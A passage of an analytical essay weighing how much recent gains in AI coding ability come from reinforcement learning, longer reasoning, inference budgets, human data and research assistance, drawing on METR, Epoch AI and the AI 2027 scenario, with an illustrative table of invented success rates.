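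The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the tests of public models. In *AI 2027*, the fourfold gain in algorithmic progress only about doubles the pace of overall AI progress, because growth in computing power also contributes. Anthropic may therefore already have had most of the speed-up that the scenario attributes to a superhuman coder when public models couldn't meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary staff work. METR's estimate might be too high, or Anthropic's internal models might be much better than the public ones. AI might also be able to speed up research this much by doing the checkable parts while people keep making the important choices.

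### Where did the gains come from?

The loop is only one reason models have become better programmers. Developers have also improved pre-training, collected solutions and demonstrations from people, let models use more computation on each task, and written better software for running agents. These changes affect each other, so adding up their separate contributions can be misleading.

Suppose a company tests a model before and after reinforcement learning, with short and long reasoning, and gets these invented success rates:

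| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 15% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25% | 60% |

Reinforcement learning raises success by 15 points with short reasoning and by 45 with long reasoning. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together raise it by 50 points, but how much of that is due to reinforcement learning depends on which change is counted first. Outsiders usually know only the final result and can't test the same base model with and without each change.

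Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use and written reasoning all arrived within a few months, just as progress sped up. Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models largely rules out pre-training as the cause of their gains, but it can't separate the effects of better training and longer reasoning.

Reinforcement learning alone hasn't always produced the gains people expected. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it had seemed a large increase in such training could bring eight-hour time horizons by then. Instead, progress on METR's tasks was only about 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

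*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's latest doubling time still amounts to about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November. Reinforcement learning may still have room to grow, or other improvements may have taken over.

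The amount of computation a model uses while working clearly matters on the longest tasks. Epoch AI notes that many coding benchmarks limit spending to $1–10 per task, whereas one MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. A model that looks weak under the usual limit might do far better with a larger budget and no further training. The software around the model may matter less. Heumann tried several programs for running the agents and found that the choice made hardly any difference, though that was only one project.

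The contribution of human data is harder to estimate. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pays the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers to record themselves doing long tasks, at a cost of about $4 billion a year. Real developers reveal little about the data they buy, so outsiders can't tell how much a coding model learned from experts and how much from its own successful attempts.

Models that help with research complicate the question further. If a coding model trained through the loop helps engineers find a better way to pre-train its successor, the gain will look like an improvement in pre-training, even though the loop contributed to it.

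Even confidential evidence hasn't answered the question. METR saw such evidence for its assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure what it meant.
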